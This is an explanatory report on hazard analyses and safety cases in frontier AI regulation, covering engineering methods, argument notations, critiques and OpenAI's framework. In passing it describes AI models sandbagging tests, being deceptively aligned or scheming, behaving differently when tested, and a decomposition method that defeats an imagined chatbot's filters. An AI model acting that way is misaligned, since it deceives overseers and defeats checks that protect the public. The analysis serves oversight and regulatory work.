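# Developer-written hazard analyses and safety cases in the regulation of frontier AI

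## What a developer-written hazard analysis is and why regulators ask for one

A developer-written hazard analysis is a document in which the company that builds a system explains how the system could cause harm, what would have to go wrong first, and which safeguards are meant to prevent it. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations have long written such documents for their regulators. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to write them too, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies usually also argue that the risk is acceptable. Engineers call a full argument of this kind, with a definite claim and supporting evidence, a safety case.

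A developer-written hazard analysis is a company's account of its own product. It may well be more detailed than anything a regulator could produce, but the company has a stake in its conclusions.

### The basic terms

A pressure cooker can illustrate most of the vocabulary of hazard analysis. The pot has a sealed lid, a weighted valve that lets steam out once the pressure reaches a set level, and a backup valve that opens if the pressure keeps climbing.

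A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. In a pressure cooker, for example, pressure beyond what the lid can hold is a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so an engineer can compare a rare burst with a frequent light scald. A *failure mode* is a particular way a system or safeguard can stop doing what it should. For example, froth from boiling beans can clog the cooker's weighted valve, the backup valve can rust shut, and the rubber seal can harden and crack.

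A *hazard analysis* is a systematic search for hazards, their causes, their consequences and the safeguards against them. An engineer who examines a pressure cooker part by part will note that the weighted valve can clog, but that the backup valve would then release the pressure. The backup valve can also clog, but it is normally not needed because the weighted valve works, so each failure looks tolerable on its own. An *integrated hazard analysis* covers the whole system, including interactions between parts and causes they share. It would include the possibility that froth from an overfilled pot of beans gets into both valves at once. The risk that remains after accounting for all the safeguards is the *residual risk*. There is always some, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

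In a *safety case*, the company sets out its reasons for claiming that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and backs them with evidence. For the cooker, the claim might be that it is safe enough for home cooking by adults who fill it no more than two-thirds full. The evidence would be burst tests and valve tests, some of them with beans. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, reduces a safety case to three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The cooker's test certificates would not be a safety case without that argument.

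Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering, apply this vocabulary to AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They take their definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard. In one of their examples, the hazard is a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The model gets this knowledge from training data too vast for the developer to remove all the relevant material. So the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another layer, training the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and training on human feedback can also make models more inclined to flatter their users. The "risk owner", here the developer, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and this side effect or spend more on reducing them.

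The vocabulary fits less well on the question of which harms count. For a cooker, a single scalded hand counts. The early proposals for frontier AI set much higher thresholds, which differed from one another. Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues ask what happens to a known fault, such as a model pursuing a badly specified goal, when the damage falls below such a threshold, and who decides. A developer could follow either definition exactly and still leave out harms that a regulator has a duty to prevent.

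### Four documents that look alike

AI developers publish several kinds of safety document that newcomers easily confuse. The table gives an invented sentence from each kind, all about the same danger.

| Document | What it covers | A sentence one might find in it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models, in advance | "Before we release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, we will add stronger safeguards." |
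| System card | One model, around its release | "The model answered 58% of the virology questions correctly." |
| Risk report | The risk from a model, as the developer judges it at a given date | "We consider it unlikely that a novice could use the model in this way." |
| Safety case | One system in one stated setting | "The model is safe enough to offer through our website for the next year, for the following reasons." |

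A safety framework is a developer's standing policy. Several developers have voluntarily published one since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. They differ in their thresholds, how often they require tests, and how far the promised response goes. Some developers commit to deleting a model in the extreme case, while others commit only to pausing.

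In a system card, the developer describes a model, reports test results, and tries to document intended uses and limitations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that adoption of such cards is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system. A developer writing a card can start from the tests it happened to run, whereas a hazard analyst has to start from what could go wrong and then check whether anyone tested for it.

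In a risk report, the developer judges how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much the safeguards help. The Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give to the European AI Office is a report of this kind. In a safety case, the developer must also defend a claim about the outcome. Buhl and colleagues illustrate this with safety frameworks. A developer that shows its new model stays below every danger threshold in its own framework has shown that it followed its policy. To have a safety case, it must also argue that models below those thresholds are safe enough, which means defending the thresholds themselves.

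In practice, these types of document overlap. Buhl and colleagues observe that system cards arguably already contain safety arguments of the form "this model is not capable enough to do serious harm", without presenting them as safety arguments. A hazard analysis may appear only as the groundwork for a risk report or safety case, rather than as a separate document. A regulator therefore has to judge a document by its content, whatever its title.

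### Why the developer writes it

The most obvious reason regulators ask developers to write the hazard analysis is that developers have much more information than outsiders. They hold the model, the training records and the test results, and they employ many of the people who can interpret them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Heads of frontier AI companies have recently promised to host independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. This would narrow the gap but not close it, because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, some of what developers know is tacit and hard to convey even when they have a duty to share it.

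The other reason is legal. In goal-setting regulation, the state sets the required result, and the company must work out and show how it will achieve it. *Regulatory reform*, an account of the British system by the consultancy Risktec, gives the underlying principle as "those that create risk are best placed to manage it". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies this principle through site licence conditions that require the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically.

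Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof to the company. The regulator starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and a missing or weak argument counts against the company. Under a law made up of detailed rules, an inspector who wants to stop a company has to find the rule it broke.

Developers know the most about their systems and also have the most to gain from a favourable analysis. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their case for goal-setting partly on developers' expertise, but they also assume that developers' incentives do not align with the public interest. They argue that market pressure pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and that an accident could cost more than a developer can pay. Their scheme therefore requires outsiders to check the developer's work closely.

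### Goals and rules

A regulator can instead prescribe what developers must do. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference between rules and principles with a motorway, where a rule sets the limit at 70 miles per hour and a principle requires drivers to travel at a reasonable speed. In AI, a rule might oblige developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, while under a principle they might only have to ensure that such models are "safe and secure". Most real regimes fall somewhere between the two.

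With rules, a company knows beforehand what it may do, and an inspector can check compliance almost mechanically and treat every company alike. Since rules are usually public and fairly short, outsiders can also judge whether the regulator is doing its job, which is much harder when the decision depends on a long technical document that may be partly secret. But the government has to know what adequate behaviour looks like before it writes a rule, and has to rewrite the rule when the technology changes. Rules also invite box-ticking and even cheating. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were built to do well in emissions tests.

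Setting goals lets a government act before anyone knows the right method and gives companies a reason to invent better ones. It also reduces legal certainty and makes enforcement more expensive, because each case must be judged individually. Reviewers may pass a poor argument because it reads well. Buhl and colleagues also warn that, over time, a regulator that never has to specify good practice may rely on the industry's knowledge and never build its own expertise. The knowledge gap that justified asking the developer would then become permanent.

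Both groups conclude that regulating frontier AI through goals is better for now than through detailed rules, because the technology changes fast, developers hold the relevant knowledge, and only a handful of well-funded companies would bear the cost. The two papers share several authors and an institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Schuett and colleagues also want regulators and third parties to oversee developers closely and regulators to build capacity urgently, and they concede that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions fail. A government that adopted only the high-level principles would come close to letting developers regulate themselves, though with more documentation.

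They also expect regulation to become more rule-based as good practice becomes established. Buhl and colleagues would let regulators learn from the safety cases of the most advanced models and write rules for later models of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues are wary of turning safety arguments themselves into fixed standards, because a safety case should fit one system in one context and change as that system does.

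### From reactors to language models

The history of safety cases begins with a 1957 fire in one of Britain's plutonium production piles at Windscale. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 confined most reactors to licensed sites, and Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to the same year. In 1974 the Health and Safety at Work Act replaced various prescriptive regulations with broad goals, and other hazardous industries adopted safety cases after accidents of their own. The first detailed proposals for frontier AI came in 2024. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, categorized the arguments a developer might make, and Buhl and colleagues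 then explained how companies and governments could use safety cases.

Both proposals drew their authority from that industrial record, but Feakins and colleagues object that they left out much of the method behind it. In engineering, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until decommissioning. They argue that the AI proposals concentrate on the moment of release, so a developer ends up calling a finished model safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of choices its designers made throughout the process, and the bird-strike test is one step among many. The criticism is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who explicitly focused on deployment decisions, but less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a document that grows during development and changes after release. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is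 little empirical evidence for safety cases even in the older industries, although most practitioners there believe in them.

Developers have since started to look at earlier stages. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", acknowledging that the company's current documents fall short of that standard.

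### What a regulator might do with the document

The least demanding use of a safety case is to inform the regulator. Buhl and colleagues describe a regime in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator cannot punish or block anyone based on them. Officials would learn about current safety practice, write better rules for less advanced systems, and gain experience reviewing safety cases before much depends on their reviews. Even an incomplete safety case is useful for this purpose if it is honest. However, the regulator has to receive it, and developers do not usually share safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that business customers could use a safety case for the model they build on, but that developers do not make one available.

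A regulator can also use the document to decide what to ask the developer. Someone who reads that a pressure cooker has two valves can ask whether beans could clog both. A reviewer of an AI safety case can ask whether the smaller claims together support the main one and whether the evidence is relevant to them, and can rerun a few of the tests. Even a weak argument is useful if the developer has written it out, because the reviewer can see which parts to question. The document also has some use after an accident, in judging whether the developer was negligent. But questions are only worth asking if someone competent can judge the answers and has the authority to require them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in Britain's arrangements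 for AI.

Finally, the document can serve as grounds for permission, as it does in nuclear power, where the regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence. The regulator then relies on the document's conclusion, so the conclusion has to be right. But Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe, and therefore that nobody can write a full and correct safety case for them. The 2024 proposal likewise warned decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods improve.

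If the burden of proof lies with the developer, a regulator who finds a serious hole in the argument has reason to refuse permission without having to prove the model dangerous. Buhl and colleagues accept this consequence and say that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until an adequate safety case for them is possible. A safety case could thus justify a refusal well before the methods are good enough to justify an approval, but only where the regulator has the legal power to refuse. The Commons committee also included the power to stop in its list of gaps.

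## How the analysis and its safety argument are built

Engineers build a hazard analysis in a fairly fixed order. They describe the system and its setting, look for hazards, trace the causes and consequences of each one, assign safeguards, estimate the residual risk and compare it with a threshold. They then write the argument that the system is safe enough. In practice they return to earlier steps, because every safeguard changes the system and may introduce a new hazard.

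An imaginary chatbot can illustrate the steps. Its developer offers it through a website and wants to stop people from using it to plan serious crimes. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A separate program, the filter, blocks dangerous text in users' messages and the chatbot's replies. An account check suspends users whose messages the filter keeps flagging.

### Describing the system and finding its hazards

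The description has to cover the setting as well as the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's files, anyone can keep a copy. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues therefore expect the safety case for an openly released model to need more foresight (*Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024). The description should also include people. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an "integrated safety analysis" as a systematic examination of a facility's processes, equipment, structures and personnel. For the chatbot, the personnel would include the staff who decide appeals against suspensions.

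One way to find hazards is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. The team divides a detailed design into sections and writes down what should happen in each. For each section, it then goes through a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "part of", and works out what each would mean there. For a pipe that should carry ten litres a minute, "no" means a blockage or an empty tank. At the chatbot's filter, "no" could mean that a user sends a photograph of a page and the filter reads only text. "Late" could mean that the filter finishes after the user has read the answer, and "part of" that it checks only the latest message in a long conversation. The resulting table has a row for each deviation, listing its causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any further action.

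In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts from a list of parts. For each part it lists the possible failures, works out their effect on the whole system, and usually scores them for severity and likelihood. An entry for the chatbot might read: "Account check does not recognise a suspended user who opens a new account. User carries on. Severity high, likelihood high." The output is again a table, with the worst entries at the top. FMEA covers single failures thoroughly, but the team normally considers one at a time and assumes that everything else works. An engineer can therefore judge the failure of each of a pressure cooker's two valves tolerable and overlook the froth that blocks both.

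### Tracing causes and consequences

A fault tree traces one bad outcome back to its causes. For the chatbot, the analyst might write "a user gets dangerous help" at the top. An AND gate goes below that, meaning that everything underneath has to happen, because the user has to get past the refusal training, the filter and the account check. An OR gate goes under each safeguard, followed by the ways to beat it, any one of which is enough.

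The analyst uses the finished tree to identify the cut sets, which are the combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the bad outcome. Most of the chatbot's cut sets would have three members, one for each safeguard. Analysts look first for cut sets with a single member, because these show where one event can defeat every safeguard. Given a probability for each basic failure, the analyst can also calculate how likely the outcome is. The NRC's *Integrated Safety Analysis Guidance Document* works through such a tree for a release of uranium hexafluoride, a toxic compound used in making nuclear fuel.

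An event tree runs in the other direction. The analyst starts with an event, such as somebody asking for help with a crime, and follows it through the safeguards in the order they come into play. The tree splits at each safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. The result is a list of possible outcomes, each with a frequency.

Analysts often use the methods together. Deviations identified in a HAZOP can serve as the starting events of event trees. An FMEA supplies basic failures for the bottom of a fault tree, and a fault tree can supply the probability for one branch of an event tree.

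### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that FMEA and HAZOP miss some properties of complex systems because these properties come from interactions between parts and disappear when an analyst takes the system apart. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to capture them. It treats an accident as a problem of inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works as designed.

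The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned refuse to accept. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assurance for AI ethics, gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples, so a loss need not be a disaster. The analyst then derives hazards from the losses. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Finally, the analyst negates each hazard to get a safety constraint. If the hazard is "the chatbot gives a user instructions for a weapon", the constraint is "the chatbot must not give a user instructions for a weapon".

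Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent.

The analyst then considers four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe. The controller might not give the command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The chatbot's account check has one command, to suspend a user. It could fail to suspend someone who is collecting instructions for a weapon. It could suspend a hospital toxicologist in the middle of a poisoning case. It could act after the last dangerous answer has gone out, or lift the suspension the next morning.

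In the last stage the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the account check might fail to suspend a dangerous user because, as the diagram shows, its only feedback comes from the filter. If the filter flags nothing, the account check does nothing, even though both programs have worked as designed. The finished analysis consists of these scenarios and the safety requirements that follow from them, each traceable to a loss.

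Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. By the engineers' estimate, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They made that estimate with hindsight, and the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, so it is only modest evidence for AI. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability tests and other existing practices. The developers' safety frameworks he surveyed describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

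### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity by changing the design, changing how people operate the system or limiting who can use it. In some industries, they also give each safeguard a target, called a Safety Integrity Level, based on how much risk it must remove. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart in the capability and safety levels that AI developers set for themselves, though Safety Integrity Levels are usually based on industry standards. They also describe the hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the action required to address it.

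An analyst can estimate the chatbot's remaining risk from figures like the following, which are all invented. People make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the chatbot. The refusal training fails with a probability of 0.1, the filter with 0.05 and the account check with 0.2. One successful attempt in 1,000 leads to harm, because most people who get a dangerous answer never manage to use it. The developer's threshold is 0.01 harmful events a year, or one a century.

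If the safeguards fail independently, the analyst can multiply the three probabilities and get 0.001. One attempt a year then succeeds, and the expected harm is 0.001 events a year, a tenth of the threshold.

Now suppose that one method defeats all three safeguards, and that people use it in 2% of attempts. The method is to break a dangerous project into small questions that each look harmless. The model answers them, the filter flags none of them, and the account check, which counts flags, is not triggered. All 20 of these attempts succeed. The other 980 face the safeguards as before and add about one more success.

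| | Safeguards fail independently | One method defeats all three in 2% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get past the refusal training | 100 | 118 |
| Also get past the filter | 5 | 24.9 |
| Also get past the account check | 1 | 20.98 |
| Expected harmful events a year | 0.001 | about 0.021 |
| Threshold of 0.01 | Met | Missed |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the right-hand column, the account check still stops most attempts overall, but it fails on 84% of those that get past the other two safeguards, which are the only ones it needs to stop. The analyst wrongly assumed that a safeguard works as well on the attempts that reach it as on attempts in general.

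Separate tests of the safeguards would hardly reveal the problem. If the testers did not know the method, they would measure the original failure rates of 10%, 5% and 20%. If they knew it and used it in 2% of their tests, they would measure 11.8%, 6.9% and 21.6%, increases too small to cause alarm. Improving one safeguard would not help much either. Halving the filter's failure rate on ordinary attempts lowers the expected harm only from 0.0210 to 0.0205. To meet the threshold, the developer would have to make the shared method fail in more than half of the cases where it now works.

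An integrated hazard analysis is meant to find this kind of connection. In a fault tree for the whole chatbot, the event "splits the project into harmless questions" would appear under all three safeguards and form a cut set on its own. An STPA diagram would show that the account check depends on the filter. An analyst who wrote a separate report on each safeguard could estimate every failure rate correctly and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 21.

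### Comparing the risk with a threshold

Goemans and colleagues did not set a numerical threshold. They thought that nobody could reliably evaluate one for frontier AI, and that a numerical result would make the methods look more rigorous than they were. They instead used the phrase "no unacceptable risk", which they conceded leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They also assumed that somebody outside the analysis had already decided what risk is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account.

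The chatbot example gives some support to both sides. Whether the chatbot met the threshold depended on the 2% figure, which no developer could measure with much confidence and which would rise if people passed the method on. But without the arithmetic, nobody would have known that this was the figure to worry about. A regulator could reasonably ask for the calculation without treating its result as a measurement.

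British safety law uses another kind of threshold. A company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and may stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for AI because the usual method of multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for human extinction. If the harm is infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. It isn't obvious that ALARP solves this, since no expense is disproportionate when the harm is infinite. Its practical advantage is that a regulator can ask what else the developer could have done, and can expect an answer even when nobody can estimate the probability.

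### Writing the argument down

Safety engineers often draw the safety argument as a diagram because a missing step is easy to overlook in prose. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). In both, a broad statement at the top branches into narrower statements, until each is specific enough for a test result or other record to support it. The table shows the argument about the chatbot in each notation.

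| Part of the argument | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| "Misuse of the chatbot causes fewer than 0.01 harmful events a year." | Claim | Goal |
| "An attempt has to beat three safeguards, so we multiply their failure rates." | Argument | Strategy |
| "The safeguards fail independently." | Side-claim | Assumption |
| "The chatbot is available only through our website." | Part of the claim's wording | Context |
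| The report on the filter tests | Evidence | Solution |

GSN has one more element, the justification, in which the writer explains why a goal or strategy is appropriate. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Goemans and colleagues preferred CAE for their AI template because newcomers find it easier to read.

In their template, most arguments take one of two forms. In a decomposition, the writer splits a claim into parts and argues that the claim holds if every part does. In a substitution, the writer replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can. For example, "the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of vulnerability tests". Each step needs a side-claim, either that the parts are complete or that the substitute is representative. The template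 also marks defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported by its evidence. "One method beats all three safeguards" is a defeater for the claim that the safeguards are independent. A reviewer short of time would do well to read the side-claims first, because they are often the hardest part to prove, yet a writer can state them in a line.

### Inability, safeguards and good behaviour

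Safety arguments about frontier models are mostly of three types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. In a safeguards argument, which the AI literature calls a control argument, the model could cause the harm but the measures around it prevent this. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth type, deference, in which the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that it has reason to trust.

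For an inability argument, the developer mainly needs capability tests and evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. This makes it the simplest type, and Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly. Once a model passes the tests, the argument no longer holds, and the developer needs one of the other types.

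A safeguards argument requires evidence about whether attackers can get round the measures. The developer also has to show that nobody will steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief could run it without the filter. A trustworthiness argument requires evidence that good behaviour in tests will carry over to untested situations. This evidence is difficult to get if a model may behave differently when tested.

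Refusal training is hard to place in this scheme. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's own refusal as an intrinsic limit on its capability, and a refusal by an outside filter as a control. Its example of an intrinsic argument combines the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" with the claim that its training makes it refuse. But a model that refuses may still have the knowledge needed to cause harm, and someone with access to its weights may be able to train the refusals away. A regulator who reads that a model "cannot" do something should find out whether the developer means that it lacks the ability or that it refuses.

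### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, worked out a detailed inability argument about cyberattacks. Their template was designed for the models of 2024, but its structure is still a useful guide to how such an argument works.

The top-level objective is that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk. A full safety case would split this into domains such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI. The side-claim is that the list covers all the major domains and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting the side-claim with third-party assessments or a hazard analysis by STPA or FMEA.

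The template follows only the cyber branch, which divides into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks divide into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the question is whether the AI could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Developers should test at least the risk models that require the least skill, on the reasoning that an AI that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are difficult for people are also difficult for AI, which is not always true.

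Developers can't test a model on a real power station, so the next step is to choose proxy tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the contestant has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. A model's score is only meaningful in comparison with people's scores, so the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, though volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

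The developer then tests the model, which might work alone, with some human help, or as an assistant to people. A low score supports the argument only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it. The testers may not have tried hard enough with prompts, tools and extra training, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They proposed fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, as evidence against both problems.

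The argument rests on a result such as "the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline". Getting from this score to the claim about cyber risk takes several substitutions, and Goemans and colleagues list defeaters for many of them. For example, evaluators may have a commercial reason to pick tasks that the model does badly on. A hostile state may hold a private collection of vulnerabilities, and a model trained on it could do better than it did in the developer's tests. Goemans and colleagues propose outside reviews of the choice of tasks, and thresholds low enough that some extra ability in the real world would not matter, though how low to set them remains a matter of judgement.

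### Reusable templates

A developer that updates its model every few months can't write each safety case from scratch. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, therefore propose templates that combine a type of claim with a suitable argument and kinds of evidence. The developer fills in the details and joins several templates into a full case. Each completed template must include the threshold or comparison it relies on, the standard its evidence must meet, and the changes that would require a new assessment.

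They add four longer patterns for situations that are common in AI and hard for traditional methods to handle. One is for hazards the developer discovers only through testing, so the safety case has to grow as they are found. Another is for systems that change after approval, sometimes because the supplier of the underlying model has updated it without telling anyone. A third is for cases where several thresholds apply and may conflict, so the developer has to state in advance how it will combine them.

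In the fourth pattern, used for tasks with no known right answer, the developer argues that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues tried this on a government system for assessing tenders, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. They concluded that the new arrangement was no worse and perhaps slightly better.

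The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one tender in 200, so "slightly better" means little. Consistency also doesn't establish correctness, since two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. The paper defines marginal risk as the difference between the two rates, but it compares its 5% limit with the AI's 2.8% rate alone. If the limit applied to the difference, the AI could be inconsistent in 8% of cases, more than twice as often as the humans, and still pass. Readers can spot this problem because the template requires a written threshold.

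A developer can fill in a template correctly and still make an unsound argument. In a barrier argument, for example, the developer points to several independent safeguards, such as human review in case an automatic filter fails. The chatbot's developer could complete this template with accurate test results for all three safeguards but be wrong that they are independent.

### The critique from safety engineering

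Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think most safety cases for frontier AI go wrong in the risk management that should come before the argument. They object to safety cases that rest on tests of a finished model, and they name steps that proposals for AI safety cases neglect. Before development starts, a developer could ask whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to follow. During training, the developer could leave material on weapons out of the data. After release, it would keep managing hazards until it retires the system.

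Feakins and colleagues also criticise work that does look beyond release. Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute discussed a separate safety case for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Feakins and colleagues object that separate cases for separate stages hide the connections between the stages. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation's training and culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest that the opposite is more plausible.

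They also find a fault in the cyber template. It supports its claim about novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument. The evidence consists of plans to monitor for new kinds of attack, to revise the safety case and to take the system offline in an emergency. The missing argument matters because these plans keep the risk acceptable only if novel attacks develop slowly enough for the developer to stop them before they do serious harm. The template contains no evidence for that premise. Goemans and colleagues list its opposite as a defeater, noting that harm could come faster than anyone can respond and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. Dividing attacks into conventional and novel covers all attacks by definition, but it leaves everything that nobody knows how to test in the "novel" half.

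As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues present a case study in GSN. The top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events: a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. For each event, they argue that the developer controls the hazard before, during and after deployment, and they attach evidence at every stage.

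The evidence comes from published research. Elsewhere, the paper discusses a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It describes the study as reducing the risk of scheming, or covertly pursuing hidden aims, from over 10% to under 1%. It treats this result as an implicit argument about risk reduction, and the remaining risk as residual risk.

The layout lets a regulator see whether the developer did anything about a hazard before the final tests. But the argument is no more complete than the work Feakins and colleagues criticise. It covers two hazards, and they acknowledge that there are many more, so its top-level goal does not follow even if the developer controls both perfectly. That goal also concerns only catastrophes, although they criticise other proposals for leaving out lesser harms. And because the evidence comes from studies of various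 models, the case study only illustrates the format, and a developer would still have to supply records of its own system.

The AI researchers can also reply that their field is young and that they have named many of these gaps themselves. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety. They note that its claims are all or nothing, though a developer would hold them with varying confidence, and that they lack a systematic way to deal with defeaters. They describe uncertainty about completeness, including whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models, as perhaps the core challenge. Buhl and colleagues likewise do not claim that their sketch of an inability argument would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

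This is a good defence against the charge of carelessness, but the gaps remain, and the York critique has some independent support. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and structured safety arguments and found that at most a tenth connected their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. Many also did not specify how good the evidence had to be, or argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe.

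## What AI developers' current documents tell a regulator

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published documents that contain parts of a safety case. OpenAI is a good starting point because it published four different kinds of document in 2026: a framework in May, the system card for its model GPT-6 Astra and a set of guidelines for training in September, and an account of its whole safety process in November. A regulator can use them to follow the company from its general policy to its decision about a particular model.

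### OpenAI's policy on acceptable risk

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The early research proposals set a far higher threshold. OpenAI sorts the risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation such as interference in elections, and loss of control over a model.

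For three of these categories, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability. A model reaches tier 2 for weapons when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches tier 3 when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment without human help. At tier 2, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were today's tools, a developer could call its model harmless because competing models already offer the same help.

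OpenAI has analyzed some risk categories much more than others. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach there exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study the risk from nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

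Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests with score thresholds set in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, while a high score leads to further study by experts. But OpenAI also treats one-time test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find better prompts and tools. This makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose 60% would indicate a new tier and the model scores 45%. If 45% is only a lower bound, the test can't rule out the new tier until somebody estimates how much better users could do. OpenAI says it allows for this with "appropriate safety margins", but its framework doesn't specify how large they are.

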